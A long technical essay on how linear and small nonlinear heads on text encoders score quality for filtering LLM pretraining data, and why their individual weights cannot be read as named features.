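Quality scores are now a common way to choose training text for large language models. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe a filter that selects educational web pages. They first had Llama 3, Meta's large language model, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. The prompt that worked best, of several they tried, told Llama to assess one criterion at a time and add up the points, so each label is itself a sum.

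They then fitted a linear regression to 410,000 of these scores. Its input came from the frozen encoder of Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, a model that turns texts into vectors for search. The filter rounds the regression's output to a whole number and keeps pages that get at least 3, so a raw score of 2.5 is enough. On the remaining 50,000 pages, it had an F1 score of 82% at this threshold. F1 combines the share of kept pages that Llama had rated 3 or higher with the share of pages rated 3 or higher that the filter kept. If both shares were 82%, the filter would keep 82 of every 100 pages that Llama rated 3 or higher, plus 18 that Llama rated lower.

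A linear head scored 15 trillion tokens of web text in only 6,000 processor hours on H100 chips, and the filter kept 1.3 trillion of them. Penedo and colleagues trained one language model on the selected pages and another on the unfiltered collection, using 350 billion tokens for each. The selection raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The score therefore captures something useful about the pages, though it is unclear exactly what.

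Several later filters extend this approach to other languages. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack et al., 2025) presents JQL, which covers 35 languages. Three large language models scored the training pages, and a small head learned to predict the scores from the embeddings of a frozen multilingual encoder, Arctic Embed 2.0. Unlike the FineWeb-Edu head, this one has a hidden layer of about 1,000 ReLU units. The best head's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with human ratings.

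Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, translated about five million web pages into English and scored the translations with the English FineWeb-Edu filter. They then trained a head with two hidden layers to predict each score from the vector of the untranslated page. Language models trained on the selected text did about as well as those trained with earlier multilingual filters. When the head was trained only on English data, the filter still clearly beat an unfiltered baseline on 21 languages. This means that much of what the filter measures has a similar position in the vectors of different languages.

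*Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) trained three separate filters for German on 500,000 pages scored by Llama 3.3. At the thresholds used, the F1 scores were 90% for coherence, 79% for information value and 72% for educational quality. The prompts and thresholds differ between filters, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but broken text is plausibly easier to detect than good teaching.

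In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) also used a small nonlinear head, in a classifier trained to tell exemplary texts from random web pages. The table compares how all these systems read their encoders.

| System | Vector | Encoder | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUM-QE, 2019 | BERT, pooling not stated | fine-tuned | linear |
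| BLEURT, 2020 | BERT's [CLS] vector | fine-tuned | linear |
| FineWeb-Edu filter, 2024 | Arctic Embed, pooling not stated | frozen | linear |
| JQL, 2025 | Arctic Embed 2.0 text embedding | frozen | one hidden layer, about 1,000 units |
| Turki and colleagues' classifier, April 2026 | XLM-RoBERTa text embedding | frozen | one hidden layer, 256 units |
| German filters, 2026 | Arctic Embed 2.0 | fine-tuned | regression, layers not stated |
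| Sabolčec and colleagues' filter, October 2026 | XLM-RoBERTa or mmBERT text embedding | frozen | two hidden layers, 3,072 units each |

The choice of a nonlinear head does not show that a linear one would have failed, because a small hidden layer adds very little computation to running the encoder and developers have little reason to leave it out. Even FineWeb-Edu's head may not be purely linear. If its developers used the standard classifier for BERT models, the vector also passed through the pooler's tanh layer before the regression.

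It is also unclear whether fine-tuning helps when labels are plentiful. When Ali and colleagues trained the whole model, it reached a clearly lower correlation on validation data than the head on a frozen encoder. They tried this for only one combination of labels and encoder, with training settings recommended for the encoder's original purpose. Better settings might have reversed the result.

### Human scores and distance from a boundary

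Unlike a head trained on graded ratings, a classifier learns only from yes-or-no labels, but its score w·h + b can still reflect how good a text is. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues tested this idea on words and images in *Beyond Labels* (2026). In one test, they split 21,979 landscape photographs that people had rated for beauty at the median rating of 5.48. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two halves using vectors from a frozen image encoder, then compared each photograph's distance from the classifier's boundary with its original rating.

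The relation was roughly a straight line:

rating ≈ a (w·x) + b

Here x is the photograph's vector, and a and b are constants for the dataset. The same pattern appeared when the classifier separated faces under 30 from older ones, and words by how positive, active or dominant they sound. The classifier's labels showed only which side of the cut-off each item fell on, not its graded score. One likely reason for the pattern is that photographs rated 5.4 and 5.5 look equally good but have opposite labels, so the best a linear classifier can do is place both near the boundary.

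Martín-Urcelay and colleagues used word vectors from word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context, and did not test sentence encoders or [CLS] vectors. Their result makes it plausible that a linear classifier on a frozen DistilBERT would also produce graded scores, but someone would have to check this against human ratings.

A fine-tuned classifier is less promising as a source of graded scores. Training pushes both mildly favourable and enthusiastic reviews away from the boundary until their errors are close to zero. The 0.9998 for "I love ice cream" indicates near-certainty about the class, not how favourable the text is. Ratings or comparisons are better training data for scoring degrees of quality.

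Comparisons are the usual training data for reward models, which score the answers of a chatbot so that further training can favour the better ones. A reward model typically has the same kind of scalar head as BLEURT, placed on a large decoder. Only the last token of a decoder can draw on the whole text, so the head reads that token's state instead of [CLS]. People choose the better of two answers, A and B, and training fits the probability of their choice:

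P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B) = σ(w·(h_A − h_B))

The constant b cancels out. With a frozen model, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two vectors. Although nobody gave the answers numerical scores, it again finds a single direction along which better answers lie further ahead.

Comparisons can also find the direction with less effort from annotators. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues simulated annotators using real human scores for words. Their classifier needed 1,310 single-word labels to reach 75% accuracy, but only 191 queries in which the annotator ranked four words and marked where the positive ones ended. Based on their measurements of how long people take, the queries would take about 55 minutes and the single-word labels about 95.

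### Tone that cosine similarity misses

Most of the multilingual filters use encoders that were not trained to judge quality. The Arctic Embed models, for example, learned to give similar vectors to texts on the same subject. Two reviews of one film should have similar vectors even if one reviewer loved it and the other hated it. A linear head might still separate them, because it can give little or no weight to the features that contribute most to their cosine similarity.

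Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested this in eleven frozen encoders released between 2021 and 2026. For each encoder, Naser Moghadasi trained a linear probe on 4,000 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and also measured a cosine margin, which is the average cosine between sentences with the same label minus the average between sentences with opposite labels. The last column of the table gives the share of the vectors' total variance that lies along the line between the two class means.

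| Encoder | Probe accuracy | Cosine margin | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (2021) | 77.4% | 0.015 | 2.4% |
| E5-large (2022) | 89.7% | 0.023 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B (2025) | 91.3% | 0.029 | 4.3% |
| Harrier-0.6B (2026) | 90.8% | 0.034 | 6.6% |

A linear head can read tone easily, but tone barely affects the cosine because it accounts for only 4.3% of the variance. For two equally common classes of unit-length vectors, the margin equals half the squared distance between the class means and cannot exceed twice the share of variance. The margin here can therefore be at most 0.086, however cleanly the two classes separate.

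An encoder from the Arctic Embed family had the smallest margin on these sentences, 0.005, but its probe still reached 82.2%. A quality filter built on that encoder could tell praise from criticism fairly well, even though a search engine built on it would mix them freely.

Training can also make tone dominate the vector. Naser Moghadasi added a small nonlinear network to each frozen encoder and trained it to give sentences with the same tone similar vectors. Tone accounted for at least 85% of the variance in the new vectors, but they were much worse at measuring general similarity of meaning. Their rank correlation on a standard test fell by about 40 points.

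Some properties were hard to read even with a probe. On the Harrier encoder, a probe for the topic of news articles beat the baseline of always guessing the most common class by 63 percentage points, and a probe for subjective language beat it by 43. A probe for irony in tweets beat it by only 4.6 points, and one for hate speech did slightly worse than the baseline. A linear head on this encoder would therefore be poorly suited to a quality judgement that depends on irony.

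### What the score actually tracks

A head learns to predict its labels, so its score can at best reproduce the standard of quality used by the people or models that supplied them. For FineWeb-Edu, the prompt directed Llama 3 to focus on primary and middle school knowledge, because the model might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages. An excellent research paper can deserve a low score under this rubric.

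The selected pages reflect this standard. Penedo and colleagues grouped samples of pages by topic and found that education, history, culture and politics were more common after filtering, while business, law, entertainment and travel were rarer. An excellent essay on film is presumably less likely to be selected than an average one on history. Language models trained on the selected pages also tended to predict Wikipedia and academic text better, and social media worse, than models trained on the unfiltered collection.

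Some labellers also give higher scores than others, and heads trained on their scores learn to do the same. In JQL, heads trained on scores from Google's Gemma gave higher marks than those trained on Mistral's scores, which gave higher marks than those trained on Llama's. The heads still ranked pages in much the same order, with correlations above 0.87. Ali and colleagues conclude that a fixed cut-off such as 3 has no general meaning, so they keep the top-ranked pages, up to a fixed percentage of the total.

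The correlation of 0.74 with human ratings measures agreement under one particular rubric, so it does not show that the score is independent of that rubric. JQL's human raters used the FineWeb-Edu prompt as their guidelines and attended a training session, because some had misunderstood the task in a trial run. The correlation is probably also higher than it would be on ordinary web pages, most of which have low educational value and vary less. Ali and colleagues chose about equal numbers of test pages from most levels of the scale.

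The standard can pass through several models. In Sabolčec and colleagues' filter, the English filter was trained on Llama's scores, and the multilingual head was trained on the English filter's scores. They found that the multilingual head could reproduce the English filter's criteria even for languages missing from its training data. This is useful if the criteria are good, but any bias in Llama's scores can also spread to more than a hundred languages.

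Besides the rubric, a score may reflect properties that merely tend to accompany quality, such as length. The table gives average document lengths for Aynetdinov and colleagues' German filters.

| Selected pages | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 786 |
| Coherent | 730 |
| High information value | 1,494 |
| Educational | 1,087 |
| All three | 1,150 |

Pages that pass all three filters are almost 50% longer than random ones. Long pages have more room for information and explanation, so this doesn't prove that the filters reward length itself. The coherent pages are slightly shorter than average, so length is not a general substitute for quality here. The filters also read only the first 1,024 tokens, so the rest of the page doesn't affect their scores. To separate the two explanations, one could group pages by length and check whether the score still agrees with human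 raters within each group.

Formatting and source are harder to rule out. Turki and colleagues took their good examples from collections of exam questions, chatbot conversations, instructions with model answers and texts based on Wikipedia. Their bad examples were random web pages. A classifier can separate the two sets by recognising informative writing or by recognising the format of a question followed by an answer.

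Turki and colleagues trained one classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to rank French web pages. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.88 with those of a classifier trained on French. Shared formatting can explain this, because a Wikipedia article or an instruction template looks similar in every language, while shared vocabulary is an unlikely explanation. They state that they could not determine whether the classifier had found abstract quality or such regularities in format.

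The language models they trained don't show which explanation is right either. Models trained on French text averaged 39.5% on a set of tests when the text was unfiltered, 40.9% when it was filtered with the French classifier, and 41.5% with the Nordic one. Repeating the procedure with another random sample of training examples could shift the French results by 0.8 points, so the Nordic classifier's 0.6-point lead could be due to chance. The improvement over no filtering is larger, but it is compatible with both explanations because, as Turki and colleagues note, formatting can be an effective guide to useful training text even if it isn't what anyone means by quality.

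They also tried harder bad examples, replacing random pages with ones that an earlier classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles. These pages were mostly fluent but not very informative. The change raised the French average from 40.9% to 41.7%. The classifier could no longer rely on fluency alone, but the good examples still came from the same collections, so it could still use their formatting. A more direct check would be to rewrite poor web pages as questions and answers, strip the markup from good articles, and see how the scores change.

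### Retraining the last layer

Giving such a shortcut more weight than merit can reduce a head's error if the shortcut is easier to read from the vector. Suppose good texts have the label 1 and poor texts −1, and the vector has one entry for merit and one for formatting. Each entry equals the label plus independent random noise, with a variance of 1 for merit and 0.25 for formatting. Least squares then gives merit a weight of 0.17 and formatting a weight of 0.67. A good text with plain formatting might have the vector (1, −1). Its score is 0.17 − 0.67 = −0.5, so the head classifies it as poor.

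The vector in this example contains the necessary information, and only the head's weights are wrong. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the same is often true of real classifiers. Their method keeps the trained encoder and fits a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. They tested it on several datasets, including bird photographs in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. On standard benchmarks, it matched or beat the best existing methods. Even for large image classifiers, retraining the last layer took only minutes on one graphics processor.

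In the example with two entries, the new set would contain as many good texts as poor ones with each kind of formatting. Formatting is then uncorrelated with the label, and least squares gives weights of 0.5 for merit and 0 for formatting. The good text with plain formatting now scores 0.5.

For text, the clearest evidence is Hill and colleagues' experiment on toxic comments. A new last layer helped only when its training data was better balanced, so the improvement came from the balance and not from the retraining itself.

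The method can also serve as a test of a quality score. One would collect texts in four groups: good and poor texts with elaborate formatting, and good and poor texts with plain formatting. If the original head does badly on good plain texts or poor elaborate ones, it probably relies on formatting. If a new head trained on equal numbers from each group does well on fresh texts from all four, merit was linearly readable all along. If the new head fails too, the encoder may not represent merit in a linearly readable form, or the new training set may be too small. (With DistilBERT's standard head, the test applies to u, the output of the ReLU layer, and not to the [CLS] vector.)

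A new head can correct for some mixing of merit and formatting. If one entry equals merit plus half of formatting and another equals formatting alone, weights in the ratio 1 to −0.5 cancel the formatting. But if the vector contains only the mixture, no choice of weights can separate the two, and a score that rises with merit will also rise with formatting.

The remedy also requires knowing the shortcut in advance, because the new examples have to be balanced for it. In a set balanced for formatting, the good texts may still tend to be longer, and the new head may then rely on length. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and found that it can raise accuracy for the worst-classified groups but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

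## Why the head's weights do not name features

The head's 768 weights are not a list of features, so reading them is not a reliable way to notice that a head relies on formatting and needs correcting. Suppose the largest weight is on dimension 412. That dimension may have nothing to do with quality, because the size of a weight depends on the choice of axes, the scale of the dimension and what the other 767 dimensions contain.

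### The same head on different axes

In the earlier four-number example, the first two entries are (1.0, −0.5) and their weights are (0.4, −0.6). If we plot both pairs as points and rotate them 45 degrees clockwise around the origin, their coordinates change.

| | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1, original | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Entry 2, original | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.30 |
| Entry 1, turned | 0.354 | −0.141 | −0.05 |
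| Entry 2, turned | −1.061 | −0.707 | 0.75 |

The two contributions add up to 0.7 in both cases. The other two entries and the bias stay the same, so the text's score is still 0.7. But entry 1, which had the largest contribution, now has a slightly negative one.

The same is true with 768 entries. If R is a rotation, then (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h for every text. A rotation also preserves the length of w, so the ridge penalty is the same. Ridge regression on the rotated vectors therefore learns the rotated weights and gives every text the same score. One rotation would put all of w on dimension 412 and leave the other 767 weights at zero. Another would give all 768 weights the same size, about 3.6% of the length of w. We can't use the labels to choose between these versions, because their predictions are identical.

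The encoder outputs its vectors on one particular set of axes, but some transformers could have used other axes equally well. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes this for models with RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that only rescales the hidden state. In these models, a coordinated rotation of every matrix that reads from the hidden state or adds to it leaves the outputs exactly the same.

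### Are DistilBERT's axes special?

DistilBERT's axes cannot be rotated freely because its layer normalisation multiplies each dimension by a separate gain. After a general rotation, that step would mix dimensions. The axes therefore form a privileged basis, a set of axes that a model's design or training treats differently from others.

Training can also give the axes a special role. Google's researchers trained BERT with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. On the first step, only the sign of each gradient matters. If two weights have gradients (3, 1), gradient descent moves them in proportion to (3, 1), but Adam moves them equally. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41) and Adam's step is proportional to (1, −1). In the original axes, that step is proportional to (1.41, 0), so Adam changes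 only the first weight.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces this to the way Adam squares each gradient entry, which gives different results before and after a rotation. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but differed by a rotation inside each attention head. The two copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam their combined query and key matrices differed by 56%.

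The head's training can depend on the axes in the same way. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that even small rotations of the data can change the linear classifier that optimisers like Adam learn. With ridge regression, rotating the vectors rotates the learned head to match, but this does not generally hold with Adam.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for a privileged basis in a decoder with 200 million parameters. They measured kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. For example, a list of 99 entries of 1 or −1 and one entry of 10 has a kurtosis above 25. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of a hidden state should have a kurtosis of about 3. The kurtosis of the decoder's hidden states was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after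 a random rotation, so the original axes differed from randomly chosen ones.

Elhage and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with a version that has no separate gain for each dimension, and the extreme values remained, so layer normalisation was apparently not the cause. They suspected Adam but did not prove it. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, then trained the same small decoder twice. The kurtosis of its activations ended more than 100 above the expected 3 with Adam, but stayed close to 3 with gradient descent and momentum. This is strong evidence that Adam was the cause in that model, although they could not explain how it produces the effect.

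The ReLU in DistilBERT's standard head also singles out particular axes, but these are the axes of u, the ReLU layer's output, not those of the [CLS] vector. Rotating the [CLS] vector need not change u, because the matrix W₁ can be adjusted to undo the rotation. Even on u, the size of a weight is partly arbitrary, because doubling a row of W₁ and its bias while halving the last layer's weights on the matching entry of u leaves every score unchanged.

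### What a privileged basis restores

High kurtosis shows that the axes are unusual but not that they correspond to meaningful properties, because a few dimensions could be large for every text. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, 2026) tested this correspondence more directly in 12 language models from six families. For each property of a word or sentence, such as whether a verb has the right form or how pleasant a word is, they found the dimension that correlated most strongly with it and measured that correlation on new examples. They then repeated the test after random rotations and after a rotation trained to maximize the match.

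The original axes did slightly better than random ones. The average gain in correlation was 0.018 for grammar, 0.032 for emotional ratings of words and 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people perceive the thing a word refers to through each sense. Ridge regression also put more of its weight on a few dimensions with the original axes than with random ones. The optimised rotation did far better than the original axes in all 12 models.

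In these models, a large weight on dimension 412 is better evidence about that dimension than a large weight on a randomly chosen axis would be about that axis, but it isn't enough to name the dimension. De Varda and colleagues point out that a privileged axis can represent more than one thing, and most of the structure they looked for did not line up with the axes. They tested no encoders, so the size of the effect in DistilBERT is unknown.

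The number 412 has no meaning of its own either. Singh notes that Adam is unaffected by reordering the dimensions or flipping their signs, so training does not favor one position over another for any property. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained decoders with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, the same depth and width as BERT-base. Two that differed only in their random seed used matching directions to predict words, but the directions that held their intermediate concepts were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated ones. Oskin also chose a random set of axes in advance and trained a model to use it, without making the model worse. DistilBERT's dimensions keep BERT's numbering because of the copied layers and the cosine loss, but a BERT trained from another seed would probably have a different numbering.

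### Different weights, identical scores

Layer normalisation makes the weights ambiguous even if nobody changes the axes. The normalised entries x̂ᵢ sum to zero, and each entry of the [CLS] vector is hᵢ = γᵢx̂ᵢ + βᵢ. If none of the gains is zero, dividing each entry by its gain and adding up the results gives

Σᵢ hᵢ/γᵢ = Σᵢ x̂ᵢ + Σᵢ βᵢ/γᵢ = Σᵢ βᵢ/γᵢ

The right-hand side is the same for every text. Call it κ. Adding c/γᵢ to every weight, for any number c, then changes the score to

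Σᵢ (wᵢ + c/γᵢ) hᵢ + b = w·h + b + cκ

Every text's score changes by cκ, so lowering the bias by cκ restores the original scores. With this bias adjustment, setting c = −γ₄₁₂w₄₁₂ makes the weight on dimension 412 exactly zero without changing any text's score.

A small case has four entries, with gains of (1, 2, 1, 0.5) and shifts of (0.5, 0, 0, 0), so κ is 0.5. Setting c = −0.8 makes the first weight, which was the largest, zero.

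| | Weights | Score of text A before bias | Score of text B before bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | (0.8, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2) | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Changed head | (0, −0.1, −0.9, −1.4) | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Text A has the vector (1.5, 2, −1, −0.5) and text B has (1.5, −2, 1, −0.5). Both scores fall by 0.4, so raising the bias by 0.4 makes the two heads equivalent. The fourth weight has changed sign and is now the largest in absolute value.

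Among weights that give the same scores, a ridge penalty selects the smallest, but their size has nothing to do with meaning. With plain gradient descent on a frozen encoder, the choice depends on the random initialization. Each step changes Σᵢ wᵢ/γᵢ by κ times the change in the bias b, so Σᵢ wᵢ/γᵢ − κb keeps its starting value. Two runs with different seeds can therefore give every text the same score but have different weights.

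The individual weights are even less constrained in a head with two outputs, because only the difference between the two classes' weights affects the prediction. The "positive" weight on dimension 412 can have any value, as long as the "negative" weight changes by the same amount.

### Scale and correlation

Even with a fixed convention for these ambiguities, weights are hard to compare across dimensions because some dimensions vary more than others. Suppose dimension 12 typically varies by 2 from text to text and has a weight of 0.3, while dimension 412 typically varies by 0.1 and has a weight of 3. Dimension 412 has ten times the weight but typically moves the score by only 0.3, compared with 0.6 for dimension 12. In DistilBERT, the gain γᵢ partly determines how much each dimension varies. Multiplying each weight by its dimension's standard deviation makes the weights easier to compare.

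This adjustment doesn't remove the effect of the penalty, which depends on the dimension's scale during training. In the earlier ridge example with one column, entries of −1 and 1, ratings of −2 and 2 and λ = 2 gave a weight of 1, so the predictions were only −1 and 1. If the entries were −10 and 10, the weight would be 40/202, about 0.198, and the predictions would be −1.98 and 1.98. The column holds the same information in both cases, but the penalty shrinks its influence much less when the entries are larger.

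Weights are also hard to interpret when dimensions are correlated, because different weights can produce the same score. If two entries are always equal and the right score is twice their common value, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all give the right score. Ridge regression returns (1, 1), because it has the smallest sum of squares. Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is the same for (2, 0) and (1, 1), so which of them it returns depends on the software. With ten equal entries, ridge gives each a weight of 0.2. A property spread over ten dimensions can therefore have smaller weights than a less important property on a single dimension.

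In practice, dimensions are more often similar than identical. Let one entry be m + e and the other m − e, where m is a property that matters and e is a small difference between them. The weighted sum is then

w₁(m + e) + w₂(m − e) = (w₁ + w₂)m + (w₁ − w₂)e

The labels determine w₁ + w₂ well because m varies a lot, but they hardly constrain w₁ − w₂. A chance relation between e and the labels could produce the weights (6, −4). The second dimension would then appear to count strongly against quality, even though it is almost a copy of the first. A stronger penalty makes such weights less likely, but it also shrinks useful ones.

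### Weights that cancel noise

A dimension can also have a large weight without carrying any information about the property. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). In their simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). Someone who read the weights as importance would wrongly conclude that both channels contain the signal.

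The earlier head that cancelled formatting with weights in the ratio 1 to −0.5 works the same way. Its negative weight doesn't mean the head penalises elaborate formatting.

A cancelling dimension can have the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes have average values of 1.5 and −1.5 on the first channel and the same average on the second. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, so when the first is high by chance, the second tends to be low. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Adding twice the second channel to the first cuts the variance within each class from 1.02 to 0.42 and raises the correlation with the class from 0.83 to 0.92, although the second channel alone has a correlation of only 0.04.

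Their remedy is to convert the weights, which they call a filter, into a pattern that shows how strongly each channel changes with the output. For a head with a single score s, the formula is

a = Σₕw / Var(s), or for each entry, aᵢ = Cov(hᵢ, s) / Var(s)

Here Σₕ is the covariance matrix of the vectors over all texts, including the differences between the classes. The entry aᵢ is the average difference in dimension i between texts whose scores differ by 1. In the example, Σₕ has the rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying it by w = (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), and dividing by the variance of the score, which is also 2.67, gives the pattern (1, 0). This correctly shows that only the first channel differs between the classes.

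The pattern depends on w only through the scores, so it is the same for all the equivalent heads that layer normalisation allows. It is also the same for weights of (2, 0) and (1, 1) on two identical dimensions. But a dimension can have a large entry in the pattern and no weight in the head, so the pattern doesn't show which dimensions the head uses. The pattern also rotates with the axes and depends on scale, so it doesn't justify calling dimension 412 "the quality feature". If the score mostly tracks length, the pattern will mostly reflect length too.

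*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) explains that structured noise, when present, largely determines the direction of a weight vector. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the filter and the pattern point the same way only if the noise within each group is equally strong in all directions.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the pattern with the classifier's weights in image classifiers. They inserted known features into images, such as a timestamp, and measured how the hidden states changed. In one network, the pattern was closer to the true direction of change than the weights were in every layer they tested, although the weights separated the images better. A head's weights can therefore separate classes well and still describe the feature poorly.

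Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes to separate hidden states that could lead a model to the right answer from those that could not. They then built directions for steering two decoders towards right answers, using the averages of the two groups of hidden states instead of the probes' weights, because a classifier's weights also cancel noise.

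### How stable the weights are

If a weight vector described a fixed property of the encoder, refitting it on other labelled texts should give nearly the same vector. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, tested this with pleased and annoyed messages on 15 topics. They repeatedly split the topics into two groups, fitted a logistic regression on each group and took the cosine between the two weight vectors. They did the same with the difference between the average vectors of pleased and annoyed messages. The table shows the English results for the final token's state in four decoders. Accuracy is for a probe trained on ten other topics.

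| Model | Probe accuracy | Cosine between mean differences | Cosine between probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 98.3% | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 100% | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.2% | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AfroLlama | 96.7% | 0.74 | 0.48 |

A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the weights differed a great deal although the classification was almost perfect. With averaged token states, the cosines were even lower, at 0.14 to 0.37. The weights differed partly because each group had at most 64 messages, far fewer than the number of dimensions, which leaves many possible boundaries. Said and colleagues also chose the layers where the mean differences agreed best, which favours mean differences in the comparison.

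The effect of the random seed depends on the method. Ridge regression on a frozen encoder has one solution, so the weights depend only on the data and the penalty. Pahde and colleagues found that their classifiers' weights also varied with the seed, especially when there were few examples. Fine-tuning changes the encoder as well, so weight 412 multiplies a somewhat different quantity in each run.

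Two heads can have very different weights and still give the same scores. If two dimensions are always equal, the weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) give every text the same score, even though their cosine is 0. One can test a DistilBERT head for this by fitting it on two separate halves of the labelled texts and comparing both the weights and the scores on new texts. If the scores agree but the weights differ, the scores are reproducible, but an explanation based on single weights would change depending on which half was used.

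### What can be read from a head

The score is safe to interpret because neither rotations nor the ambiguity from layer normalisation change it. It can be used to rank new texts and can be compared with human ratings of them. The projection onto w gives the same ranking, but its unit is less stable because adding c/γᵢ to the weights changes the length of w. Ridge regression on centred but otherwise unscaled vectors avoids this problem by always choosing the shortest of the equivalent weight vectors.

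For a single prediction, the contributions of the dimensions are also exact, provided that one states what they are relative to. With h̄ as the baseline vector and s̄ as its score,

s − s̄ = Σᵢ wᵢ(hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)

Suppose the average vector in the four-number example is (0.8, −0.1, 2.1, −0.2), which has a score of −0.11.

| Entry | Contribution relative to zero | Contribution relative to the average text |
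|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The second column adds up to 0.81, the difference between 0.7 and −0.11. Entry 1 has the largest contribution relative to zero but hardly distinguishes this text from an average one. The average is usually the better baseline for DistilBERT, because it removes the constant shifts βᵢ. An edited version of the same text is also a good baseline. If someone removes a paragraph of evidence from an essay, the contributions show exactly how the change in score is divided among the dimensions.

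With DistilBERT's standard head, this calculation is exact only if the same entries of u are positive for both texts, because otherwise the effective weights differ between them. Even with a linear head, the division among dimensions depends on the version of the head and the choice of axes. Adding c/γᵢ to each weight or rotating the axes changes the contributions of individual dimensions but not their total.

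## What experiments found in single dimensions

A dimension might still have its own meaning, even though the head's weight on it does not reveal one. A common way to look for one is to run many sentences through the encoder, sort them by their value on that dimension and read the ones at the top. If they are all questions about music, for example, the dimension may be related to music.

### The interpretability illusion

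Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on the final [CLS] vectors of BERT-base without fine-tuning, which are the vectors that DistilBERT learned to imitate. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and novels. For dimension 221, three of the collections gave these results:

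| Collection | Sentences with the highest values on dimension 221 |
|---|---|
| Quora questions | ask what a particular song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | describe someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase |

Someone who had seen only the Quora list would probably have called this the song dimension.

To find out how common this is, annotators read lists of ten sentences and noted any property that several of the sentences shared. Some lists contained the sentences with the highest values on a single dimension, some contained those with the highest values along a random direction, and some were random samples. The annotators knew which collection a list came from but not whether it was a random sample. Two annotators judged each list.

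| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on one dimension | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sample | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The top-ten lists of sentences for dimensions nearly always look meaningful, but no more so than the lists for random directions. Where annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for dimensions and 6.9 for random directions. The patterns also changed with the collection of sentences, with an average of 2.5 distinct ones per dimension. A convincing list is therefore weak evidence for naming a dimension after its pattern. The samples are too small to rule out a slight advantage for dimensions over random directions, like the one de Varda and colleagues measured in other language models.

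### Why any direction seems to have a meaning

Sentences with similar content have similar [CLS] vectors, so the vectors form clusters. The sentences with the highest values along any direction have vectors at the outer edge of the whole set, and several of these vectors are often from the same cluster.

Suppose the vectors had two entries instead of 768. Quora has a cluster of song questions near (3, 1) and one of maths questions near (1, 3), while the novels have a cluster about pockets near (2, −1) and one about flirting near (−1, 2). Sorting by entry 1 puts song questions first in Quora and pockets first in the novels. Sorting along the arbitrary direction (1, 2) puts maths questions and flirting first, and this order looks just as meaningful.

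Bolukbasi and colleagues found support for both parts of this explanation. A linear classifier identified which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy, so the collections occupy different regions. The top sentences also overlapped more with each other's close neighbours when annotators had found a pattern. But on a scale from 0 to 1, this overlap averaged only 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one, so clusters may not be the whole explanation.

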